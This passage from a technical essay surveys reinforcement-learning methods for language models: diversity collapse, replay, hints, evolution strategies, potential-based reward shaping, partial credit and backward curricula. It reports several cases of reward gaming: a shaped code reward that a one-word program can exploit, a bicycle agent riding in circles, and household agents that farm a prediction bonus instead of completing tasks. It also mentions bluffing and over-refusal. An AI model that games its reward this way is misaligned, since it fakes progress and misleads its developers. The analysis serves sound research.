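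Coverage matters more when a checker can pick out the one good answer among many. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, which involved searching through many candidate proofs.

### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove a model has learned nothing new. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further updates on that problem can't raise it, but they still concentrate the model on fewer kinds of solution. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, pass@1 on two math benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

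They also followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that training produces some real gains despite the overall decline, although it comes from 7-billion-parameter models trained on one set of math problems.

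The starting model explains part of the disagreement. *Mirage or Method?* reports that many surprising results, such as learning from a single problem or from meaningless rewards, appear only when the model already does well on the task by pass@k. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k across a wide range of k. They attribute the difference from Yue and colleagues' result to a different starting model and more rollouts per problem.

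*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that developers separate the tasks of preserving rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones, because rewarding only correct answers mixes them together. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training improves arithmetic by changing the distribution of final outputs, while leaving the model's internal representations of errors largely unchanged. Similarly, in the bluffing experiments, collapsed models still represented which problems were derivable.

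The results suggest that ordinary training mainly makes existing behavior more reliable, and sometimes produces new behavior if the model succeeds often enough on hard problems. Most of the evidence comes from math and programming problems and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### More rollouts and more varied ones

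The simplest way to find rare behavior is to sample more responses to each prompt. Wu, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with either 16 or 64 responses per problem. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems whose responses all receive the same reward. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose to 54.3% with 16 responses and to 60.5% with 64. Both runs used 8,192 responses per batch, so the 64-response run covered fewer problems in each batch.

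Sampling more rollouts becomes impractical when the behavior is very rare, and it doesn't help when the intermediate changes lower the reward. Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 rollouts improved pass@k slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one as k increased.

An entropy bonus makes the model's choice of each token more varied, but its behavior may not become more varied as a result. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that ProRL's average entropy per token was higher than the starting model's (0.52 compared with 0.44), while the entropy of its final answers was about half as high (0.66 compared with 1.30). A bonus for token entropy could therefore leave the model exploring a narrower range of answers. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, helped Yue and colleagues' trained models only slightly.

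Other methods reward variety more directly. Hayes and colleagues describe Vector Policy Optimization, which trains a model to produce sets of answers that cover different trade-offs among several rewards. This method improves pass@k but lowers pass@1.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues' method instead gives most of its weight to problems where every rollout failed. Under GRPO, those groups of rollouts provide no training signal. In this method, a wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and the optimizer doesn't subtract the group's average, so each failure makes the sampled wrong answer less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including right answers. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 53.3% for the starting model, 46.7% after GRPO and 63.3% with this method. The competition has 30 problems, so the method's gain over the starting model is three problems.

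The method is somewhat less reliable on the first attempt, scoring 75.6% on an easier math test compared with GRPO's 77.5%. Its updates on failed groups also teach the model only what to avoid. If a prompt has thousands of plausible wrong answers, suppressing a few of them does little to raise the chance of the right one.

### Replaying rare successes

Developers can store rare successes and train on them again. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) used this method to test whether some problems stay hard because the model sees too few successes. They trained three small models on math with GRPO and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time.

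| Model | Still below 10% despite successes | Learned | No success in at least one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3B | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The first two columns count only problems with the same outcome in all three training runs. Roughly half of these never improved, even though the model had sampled correct answers to them.

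For the replay experiment, Chen, He and Zhao sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept eight, of which exactly one was correct. If none of the 32 was correct, they reused a stored success, using each one at most twice. This gave hard and easy problems the same ratio of successes to failures. The learnable problems then improved more slowly, but the unlearnable ones still didn't catch up. Using 64 rollouts on the unlearnable problems alone didn't close the gap, and neither did removing the KL penalty or training on correct solutions from another model.

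A likely reason is that many of the successful solutions reached the right answer by luck, so replaying them reinforced faulty reasoning. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region. It mistook the region for a square, calculated the square's area, multiplied by an irrelevant factor of one eighth and got 32, which was the correct answer.

The gradients from correct answers to these problems also had little in common with the gradients from other problems. This coupling was too weak for progress on other problems to carry over, whereas in the bluffing and abstention experiments, too much coupling between prompts spread the wrong behavior. Chen, He and Zhao also tried adding subproblems whose answers together would solve the original problem. The models learned the subproblems easily but still made little progress on the original. Learning the parts separately may therefore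 not be enough for a model to learn to combine them.

Further training on 20 billion tokens of text before reinforcement learning made the gradients more similar in a related Llama model, but Chen, He and Zhao didn't report whether that model then learned the hard problems. Their experiments used only small models, and the 10% cutoff is convenient but doesn't mark a natural boundary.

### Hints and worked solutions

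If the model can't find a solution, the developers can show it part of one. Wu, Li and colleagues put the first 80% of a human-written solution in the prompt and asked the model to derive its own answer. They sampled 64 responses to each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems with the hint and another 64 without it. The hint raised the share of problems solved only slightly, from 68.6% to 70.8%, because the model solved 5.85% of the problems only with the hint but another 3.61% only without it.

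The gain was small, probably because the model couldn't always follow the human reasoning and the automatic grader sometimes rejected sound answers, especially to proof-style questions. A hint also changes the prompt, so success with the hint doesn't guarantee success without it.

Their method, ReGFT, deals with that by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. They collected the model's own correct solutions to hard problems, generated with and without hints, and trained the model to imitate them. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning with DAPO, using 64 rollouts per problem.

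| Preparation before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| Own correct solutions, no hints | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| Own correct solutions, with and without hints | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

Hints helped on all three tests, but by at most 2.9 points compared with no preparation. Increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 64 without preparation added 3.7 to 6.2 points. Still, the two methods can be combined, and hints can supply a solution that would take too many rollouts to find by chance.

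Training directly on the human solutions worked much worse, even after reinforcement learning. Wu, Li and colleagues think the model has trouble learning from reasoning that is too unlike its own. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues' results show that supervised training can broaden what a model finds. On Minerva, a Qwen model trained on example solutions solved 66.9% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 55.2% for one trained with DAPO on the same dataset, although the DAPO model did better on the first attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the share of problems solved well above the starting model's at every number of attempts.

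Some methods help the model during reinforcement learning itself. One starts a rollout with the opening of an expert's solution when the model's own attempts fail, much as Go-Explore returns to a promising place before exploring. Ding and colleagues paired answers from different rollouts to assemble a combination that the model rarely produced in a single rollout.

For behaviors such as honesty and consistent refusal, examples of the complete behavior may be easier to write than solutions to olympiad problems. But as with Beacon, examples that show only when to refuse can increase over-refusal.

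### Searching over the model's weights

Evolution strategies vary the model's weights, unlike the methods so far, which vary its responses. They make copies of the model, add random noise to each copy's weights, score every copy on the task, and shift the original's weights in the direction of the noise that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to fine-tune all the parameters of billion-parameter language models this way.

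Only about 30 randomly changed copies of the model are enough. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that only a few directions in weight space matter much to the reward, and that many random changes therefore share some helpful component. But with a fixed amount of noise, the reward often rises and then falls, under both GRPO and evolution strategies.

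Hayes and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When allowed about two or more attempts per problem, models trained with evolution strategies usually did better than those trained with reinforcement learning. They also kept outperforming the starting model up to 128 attempts, the most the researchers tested, while the models trained with reinforcement learning did not.

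Evolution strategies might also cross a valley, because they climb a smoothed version of the reward:

$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Averaging over nearby weights can erase a narrow valley, but a wide one remains. The two-trait example, with one parameter for checking and one for revising, shows how much noise it can take to erase a valley. Suppose the noise acts on the log-odds of each trait, and the model again starts by showing each 10% of the time. Exact ascent on the smoothed reward still ends with neither trait when $\sigma=3$, but it ends with both when $\sigma=5$. Noise of that size routinely moves the rate of checking from 10% to 94% or to below 0.1%. Changes that large throughout a language model's weights would probably ruin its text.

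None of these studies shows evolution strategies crossing a valley that gradient training can't. Better pass@k on math problems isn't evidence of this, because a method can preserve more kinds of solution without passing through lower-scoring behavior. A direct test would run both methods on a task whose payoffs indicate a valley, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's three-level logic problems at a payoff ratio of 0.92, and compare how often each produces an honest model.

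## When does reward for partial progress help?

Developers can reward a model for progress toward the complete behavior instead of searching harder for it. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can backfire if the model can earn the reward without making progress. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point (described in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

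### A bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged

The slides explain a paper with the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The developer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

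where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=1$, riding away from the goal costs exactly as much as riding toward it earns, so a full circle earns nothing.

To see what the bonus does to a whole episode, add it up over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which doesn't depend on what the agent did. Every policy's expected reward from $s_0$ shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. The same holds from any later state, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

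Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy receive the most reward. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the developer has to check. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the theorem to potentials that change over time.

### Why the bonus cancels in GRPO

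For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so they share $\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the end, the bonus changes every rollout's total by the same amount, which cancels when the group mean is subtracted. For example, if the prompt has a potential of 0.4, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. With or without the bonus, the successful rollout is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it.

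So if training gives each response a single score, this kind of shaping has no effect. It can't remove a reward valley, because a valley is a difference in total reward between behaviors. If checking without revising earns 0.05 less than doing neither, it still earns 0.05 less with the bonus.

The condition on the final potential matters more for language models than for bicycles. A response only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and any set of step bonuses can be written as differences in a potential equal to the total bonus collected so far. Whether the bonuses are harmless therefore depends only on whether this potential ends at the same value for every response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives the prompt a potential of zero and the finished response a nonzero one, so the step bonuses add up to an extra score for the finished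 response. That score can change which response earns the most.

Shaping can help more when each token gets its own credit. Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so when a mistake in the last line makes a response fail, the good setup before it gets the same negative credit. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success at the start, 80% after a good setup and 0% after the mistake. If the shaping potential is this chance of success, the setup gets +0.3 and the mistake gets −0.8. These sum to −0.5, the credit every token would have received without step-level credit.

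This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction if the estimates are accurate. In the example with one parameter per trait, training would still end with neither trait.

Shaping does give some algorithms a head start. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, the shaping bonus leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so this result doesn't apply to it.

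### Paying for the parts

To remove a valley, a bonus has to change the totals. In the two-trait example, checking costs 0.05 on its own and revising costs 0.20. If the developer pays the model back those amounts whenever it checks or revises, the expected reward becomes

$$J(a,b)=0.60+0.40\,ab,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are again the probabilities of checking and revising. Both slopes are now positive, so from a starting point of 10% each, both traits become more common.

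The developer can withdraw the bonus once the model shows both traits often enough. The threshold is about 29% of the time for each trait. If the bonus stops when each is at 25%, exact gradient ascent takes the model back to doing neither, whereas at 35% the model goes on to do both. Even at 35%, revising still lowers the reward at first and becomes rarer for a while, but checking increases fast enough to make revising worthwhile again.

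In this example the bonus could also be permanent, because doing both still earns the most. A permanent bonus becomes a problem when a model can earn it without the behavior it is meant to encourage. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 is for passing tests. A program that prints one word is guaranteed 0.6. Serious attempts that pass every test half the time and crash the other half also average 0.6. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), bonuses that repeat at every step can also favor longer attempts.

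### Problems the model had never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to teach a model to solve problems it had never solved before. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of similar programming problems. Several families adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the game, so the model couldn't have seen solutions during pretraining. A program can remove the color at the front of the tape and use it to choose the next step, or add a color to the end.

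In the HAS family, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The starting model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, solved 0% of these problems with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 HAS problems using GRPO with no KL penalty, with 48 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt.

| Reward | What happened |
| --- | --- |
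| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | Training stalled |
| Share of tests passed | Reward leveled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then the all-or-nothing reward | Full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 updates after the switch, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% |

Rare successes help explain the long flat stretch. With 768 rollouts per update, a success rate of 0.01% yields one success about every 13 updates. Standard GRPO gives a lone success among 16 rollouts an advantage of about +3.9, so even these rare successes affect training. The example with one logit per behavior also had a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so a sudden jump doesn't require a sudden discovery. Sun and colleagues, however, describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy.

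DELTA mainly illustrates a reward plateau. Under the all-or-nothing reward, every incomplete program earns zero, so the model never has to give up reward on the way to a complete solution. No shortcut earns anything either. With credit for each test passed, programs that pass more tests earn more, and the model improves until it produces a few complete solutions.

The partial credit may have created a small valley of its own, though. A crude program can pass many tests, and it might pass fewer when it is halfway rewritten into one that works in general. This could explain why the partial reward leveled off and why the all-or-nothing reward then did better, since it gives zero to both the crude program and the half-rewritten one. Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

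They also tried replacing the warm-up with a curriculum. The model practiced on basic Manufactoria families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally trained on HAS. It learned nearly all of HAS after practicing on REGEX, which also involves matching patterns in the tape. Its success rate on HAS stayed low after COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. Similar difficulty therefore wasn't enough, and REGEX seems to have helped because it uses the same kind of reasoning as HAS. But all the runs used the same random seed, so each half of this comparison appears to rest on one run.

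The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose modestly, then leveled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. On REGEX, which the starting model could occasionally solve, a warm-up of 100 updates made training faster and steadier. The abrupt jump on HAS also occurred with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

### Faster learning without a better result

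Partial credit has helped less on more ordinary programming problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. They compared an all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of tests passed, using both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of test problems solved after 768 updates.

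| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, partial credit gave the DeepSeek model a clear lead early in training, but it later disappeared. Li and colleagues also tried a schedule like the one in DELTA, with partial credit for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest. It ended at 40.6% on the first attempt and 57.8% within 16 attempts, almost the same as the all-or-nothing reward alone.

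To find out why, they took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which none of its 16 rollouts passed every test. An update based on partial credit barely changed the probability of a known correct solution, even though partial credit should help most on these problems, where the all-or-nothing reward gives no signal.

The number of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being right. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and outscored a program that had a bug but was closer to a correct solution. Li and colleagues used another model to label which failed attempts needed only small repairs and which took an unhelpful approach. On 225 of the 392 problems, the update made at least one unhelpful attempt more likely and at least one repairable attempt less likely. The exact count is uncertain because a model assigned the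 labels, but they fit the direct measurement of the updates.

In DELTA, all the problems came from one family, so solving one could teach the model something about the rest. That may be why a few successes were enough there. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment could already solve many of their training problems, so the all-or-nothing reward gave them plenty to learn from.

Results are also mixed for agents that plan trips. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to produce itineraries that satisfy every constraint, such as a budget. The partial reward adds credit for each constraint satisfied to the reward for complete success. The table shows the share of 1,000 test trips that satisfied every constraint.

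| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Partial credit throughout | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Partial credit, then complete success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The staged reward did best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest, though the gaps at 1.5 billion parameters are small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models need more guidance early on, but that doesn't explain why withdrawing the guidance hurt the 7-billion-parameter model. Partial credit may be a better guide here than in programming, because every constraint it rewards is also part of a correct answer.

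### Credit for single steps

Step-level rewards are meant to credit a good step even when the response fails. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a common version in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each math solution at five points and had the model continue four times from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success at that point, then rewarded each segment of the solution with the change in that estimate over that segment. This is potential-based credit with the chance of success as the potential.

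With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the step-level method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates, while the step-level method made only 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. At equal training time it was 7.8 points behind. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points. Singh and colleagues also tried a small learned predictor that needs no continuations. At equal tokens it scored within a point of GRPO, and one version was slightly ahead, but it trailed at equal training time.

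These results come from small models and short solutions, and more precise credit may help more in long tasks. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested two step-level methods on a task that the starting model never solved. Neither method learned anything, even with about five times as much training. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step has an estimated value of zero. Both methods worked on an easier version that the starting model solved about 20% of the time. Step-level credit of this kind therefore depends on successes, which a model on a plateau lacks.

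An approach that needs fewer resources is to give credit to the steps where a checker can detect progress. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this for a 14-billion-parameter customer-service agent that changes orders in a database. The researchers trained every version on the same batch of rollouts, so the results cover only the very start of training. The scores are the average share of required outcomes the agent achieved on new tasks.

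| Credit | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 52.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 48.4% |
| Partial credit, same for every step | 56.3% |
| Partial credit, only for steps with visible progress | 51.0% |
| Partial credit, for random steps | 51.3% |

Partial credit helped only when all steps shared it. Success took five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer and the order before exchanging an item. But in 98% of rollouts, the database moved closer to the goal in only one step, usually the final change. Rewarding only that step gave no credit to the lookups that made it possible. Many parts of honesty or self-checking also have no visible effect until the end. The partial credit didn't have to be precise. A version with only three reward levels kept 96% of its advantage over the all-or-nothing reward.

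### How a tiny bonus can take over

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes even a small, bounded bonus risky. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted what it would see next, and earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These bonuses can add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, which is 1% of the reward for success. The theorem doesn't cover them, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions and doesn't have to end at zero.

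All eleven runs that kept this bonus with the standard normalization collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents learned to stay in predictable situations, where they made perfect predictions but never completed a task. When every rollout in a group fails, the bonus can be the main difference between their rewards. The division in the normalization then cancels the bonus's size, as it did with the penalty for wrong answers, so cutting the bonus to a tenth didn't help.

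A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus but without the division succeeded on 51.6% of tasks, compared with 52.6% for an agent trained with neither, so the bonus did not help even when it was safe.

### When to withdraw partial credit

The two-trait example suggests that developers should withdraw partial credit once the model can keep improving from the final reward alone. For a plateau, this requires enough complete successes in the samples to learn from. For a valley, the parts must also raise the final reward on average, given how often the model currently combines them. A developer can check both conditions by scoring the current rollouts with the final reward, which takes almost no extra compute.

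The rule also needs a deadline. If complete successes stop becoming more common while the model still earns partial credit, more partial credit is unlikely to help. The developer should then switch to rewarding only complete successes, if there are any for the model to learn from.

| Case | Complete success | Switch under this rule? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DELTA, HAS | Under 0.01% after partial reward leveled off | Yes, because of the deadline | Nearly 100%, after about 450 flat updates |
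| DELTA, PREPEND | None | No, the final reward gives no signal | Partial credit failed too |
| LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, 7B | Common | Yes, early | Same as never using partial credit |
| Trip planning, 3B | 12% at the start | Yes, early | Staged reward did best |
| Trip planning, 7B | 20% at the start | Yes, early | Staged reward did worst |
| Household tasks, 4B | Falling from about update 45 | Yes, before the fall | 40% with early withdrawal, 0% with late withdrawal |

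The rule fits most of these cases, but I chose it with them in view, so this is a weak test.

The 7-billion-parameter trip planner succeeded often enough to continue training without partial credit, but it did better when training kept the credit. Partial credit that rewards only real parts of a correct answer may therefore be worth keeping even after a model can learn without it.

Most of these cases are also plateaus. The best evidence for a valley comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who gave generous rewards and then cut them. One of their models recovered even though they made the cut slightly too early by their rule, much as the two-trait model can recover from 35%.

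The way developers withdraw partial credit also matters. *AtomicRL* (2026), a study of robot control, and *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) both reduce it linearly to zero. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a gradual reduction may have little effect in groups where every rollout fails. In Wang's late-withdrawal run, the agent's success was already collapsing when the bonus was still about two thirds of its original size, and it didn't recover after the bonus had faded to almost nothing. Developers should therefore either leave out the division when they phase out partial credit gradually, or switch the credit off completely while the model still succeeds at the task.

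## When do easier tasks lead to the full behavior?

A curriculum changes which tasks the model attempts, usually moving from easier to harder ones, while reward shaping changes the reward for an attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov make the same distinction between task curricula and their own schedule, which kept the logic problems the same and cut the reward. Under a curriculum, the model still has to complete a task to earn the full reward, so there is no bonus to withdraw later. But an easy task can reinforce the wrong behavior if the model can complete it with a shortcut.

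### Starting near the end

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, since $0.5^{10}=1/1{,}024$. If the developers supply the first nine steps and ask only for the last, it succeeds half the time. Once it does the last step reliably, they supply only the first eight. The model must now do two steps, but it has already learned the second, so it again succeeds about half the time.

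This is a backward curriculum. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* that it replaces one nearly hopeless search with a series of easy ones. The arithmetic assumes that the steps are cleanly separate and that learning an earlier step doesn't undo a later one.

Work in robotics and games has made tasks easier by starting the agent near the goal, then moving the start farther back. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this with simulated robots, and *Backplay* (2018) moved the start backward through a recorded game. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) did the same in a game where random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. It used one recorded game that scored 71,500 points, and moved the start earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's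 attempts matched the recording's score from that point on. The trained agent scored 74,500 points. In a toy task, the paper also showed that training time grew with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall.

All of these tasks involve a reward plateau. A backward curriculum can also take a model across a reward valley if the parts of the behavior come in a fixed order. In the two-trait example, if every attempt starts from a draft that has already been checked, the model only chooses whether to revise, and revising raises its reward from 0.55 to 0.75.

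Suppose this practice raises the rate of revising to 95% while checking stays at 10%. When training returns to the full task, checking adds 0.33 to the expected reward. Revising still lowers the reward at first, because the model rarely checks. But the rate of checking passes 50% while revising is still above 90%, and exact gradient ascent then ends with the model doing both.

The order of practice can matter too. In the worst-case chain of states described earlier, training from all the states at once made the model less likely to continue before it had learned the later states that make continuing worthwhile. A strictly backward order would not train from the early states until continuing had become worthwhile.

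### Backward curricula for language models

In a backward curriculum for a language model, the developers put the opening of a correct solution in the context and have the model finish it. Hints work similarly, but a backward curriculum shortens the opening until the model has to write the whole solution.

In an early test, described in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the starting point backward in five or six stages. This did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new stage began. They suspect the model overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages. Mixing all the starting points together worked better, beating ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Llama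 model.

Amani and colleagues kept the backward order but set the pace separately for each problem. Their method, AdaBack, reveals less of a solution when the model's average reward on that problem is above a threshold and more when it is below. They tested it on a task where the model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit in each pair can be anything, but the second depends on the first, on the input and on the previous pair. A random output is entirely correct about once in 65,536 attempts.

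After supervised training on 1,024 examples and then ordinary reinforcement learning, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had learned only the output format. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 updates, while Xi and colleagues' mixture reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 updates. The mixture compared better with AdaBack on ordinary math, and it did slightly better than AdaBack on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

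The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on a harder version that joins two of its problems into one.

| Training | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | Joined problems, 1B | Joined problems, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.9% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 72.7% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| AdaBack only | 39.2% | 73.3% | 8.5% | 49.2% |
| Supervised, then AdaBack | 43.2% | 70.7% | 11.3% | 42.2% |

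AdaBack scores 0.6 to 6.5 points higher than the second row, which is the fairer comparison. Its advantage over reinforcement learning alone is much larger, but AdaBack uses worked solutions, and supervised training on worked solutions brings most of the same improvement. AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred updates.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the revealed opening throughout training so that about half of the attempts succeed. With eight attempts, four successes and four failures give 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to compare, while one success gives seven. Over roughly the last fifth of training, the openings shrink to nothing. On hard math problems, the method reached 2.1 times ordinary GRPO's accuracy with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times with a 1.7-billion-parameter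 one. Both methods used the same amount of training compute, not counting the initial runs that set the length of the openings. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes its openings from correct solutions that the starting model produced in earlier sampling, so they needn't come from people or stronger models.

When agents act over many turns, attempts get longer as the start moves backward, and a single reward at the end again gives little information about which action helped. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each attempt in two. The agent takes a few actions, then tries several ways of finishing from each situation it reaches. The opening actions get credit if they lead to situations from which the agent finishes more often. The method compares each ending only with other endings from the same situation.

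Du and colleagues also added a forward stage after the backward one, in which the agent starts from the beginning and explores on its own. Without it, the agent would practice only from points on a reference solution and would rarely see the situations its own choices lead to. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method succeeded on 90.1% of simulated household tasks, compared with 83.0% for an earlier backward curriculum and 72.8% for GRPO. They took the last two figures from other papers.

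### Which easier examples break a deadlock?

Backward curricula need worked solutions. Without them, developers can still add easier problems of the same kind. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* tested this on a search problem. The model gets a shuffled list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the center to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the center has ten branches, each ten nodes long. The starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, never solved this version.

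Four training methods stayed at zero. One was a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and two were the step-level methods described earlier. The fourth rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety, but it weighted failures so heavily that the model began repeating the same characters.

The researchers also tried having a stronger model, which could finish the hard problems about 65% of the time, give credit for individual steps. About half of the steps received some credit, but the trained model still solved none of the problems. A training signal can therefore be frequent and still fail to point toward the solution.

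They then went back to the plain method and changed only the training data, making half of it easier.

| Easier graphs in the mix | Result on the hard graphs | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five branches, five nodes each | Solved | A search that carried over |
| Two branches, five nodes each | Not solved | To try two branches, then answer |
| Five branches, two nodes each | Not solved | To look up the endpoint in the list |
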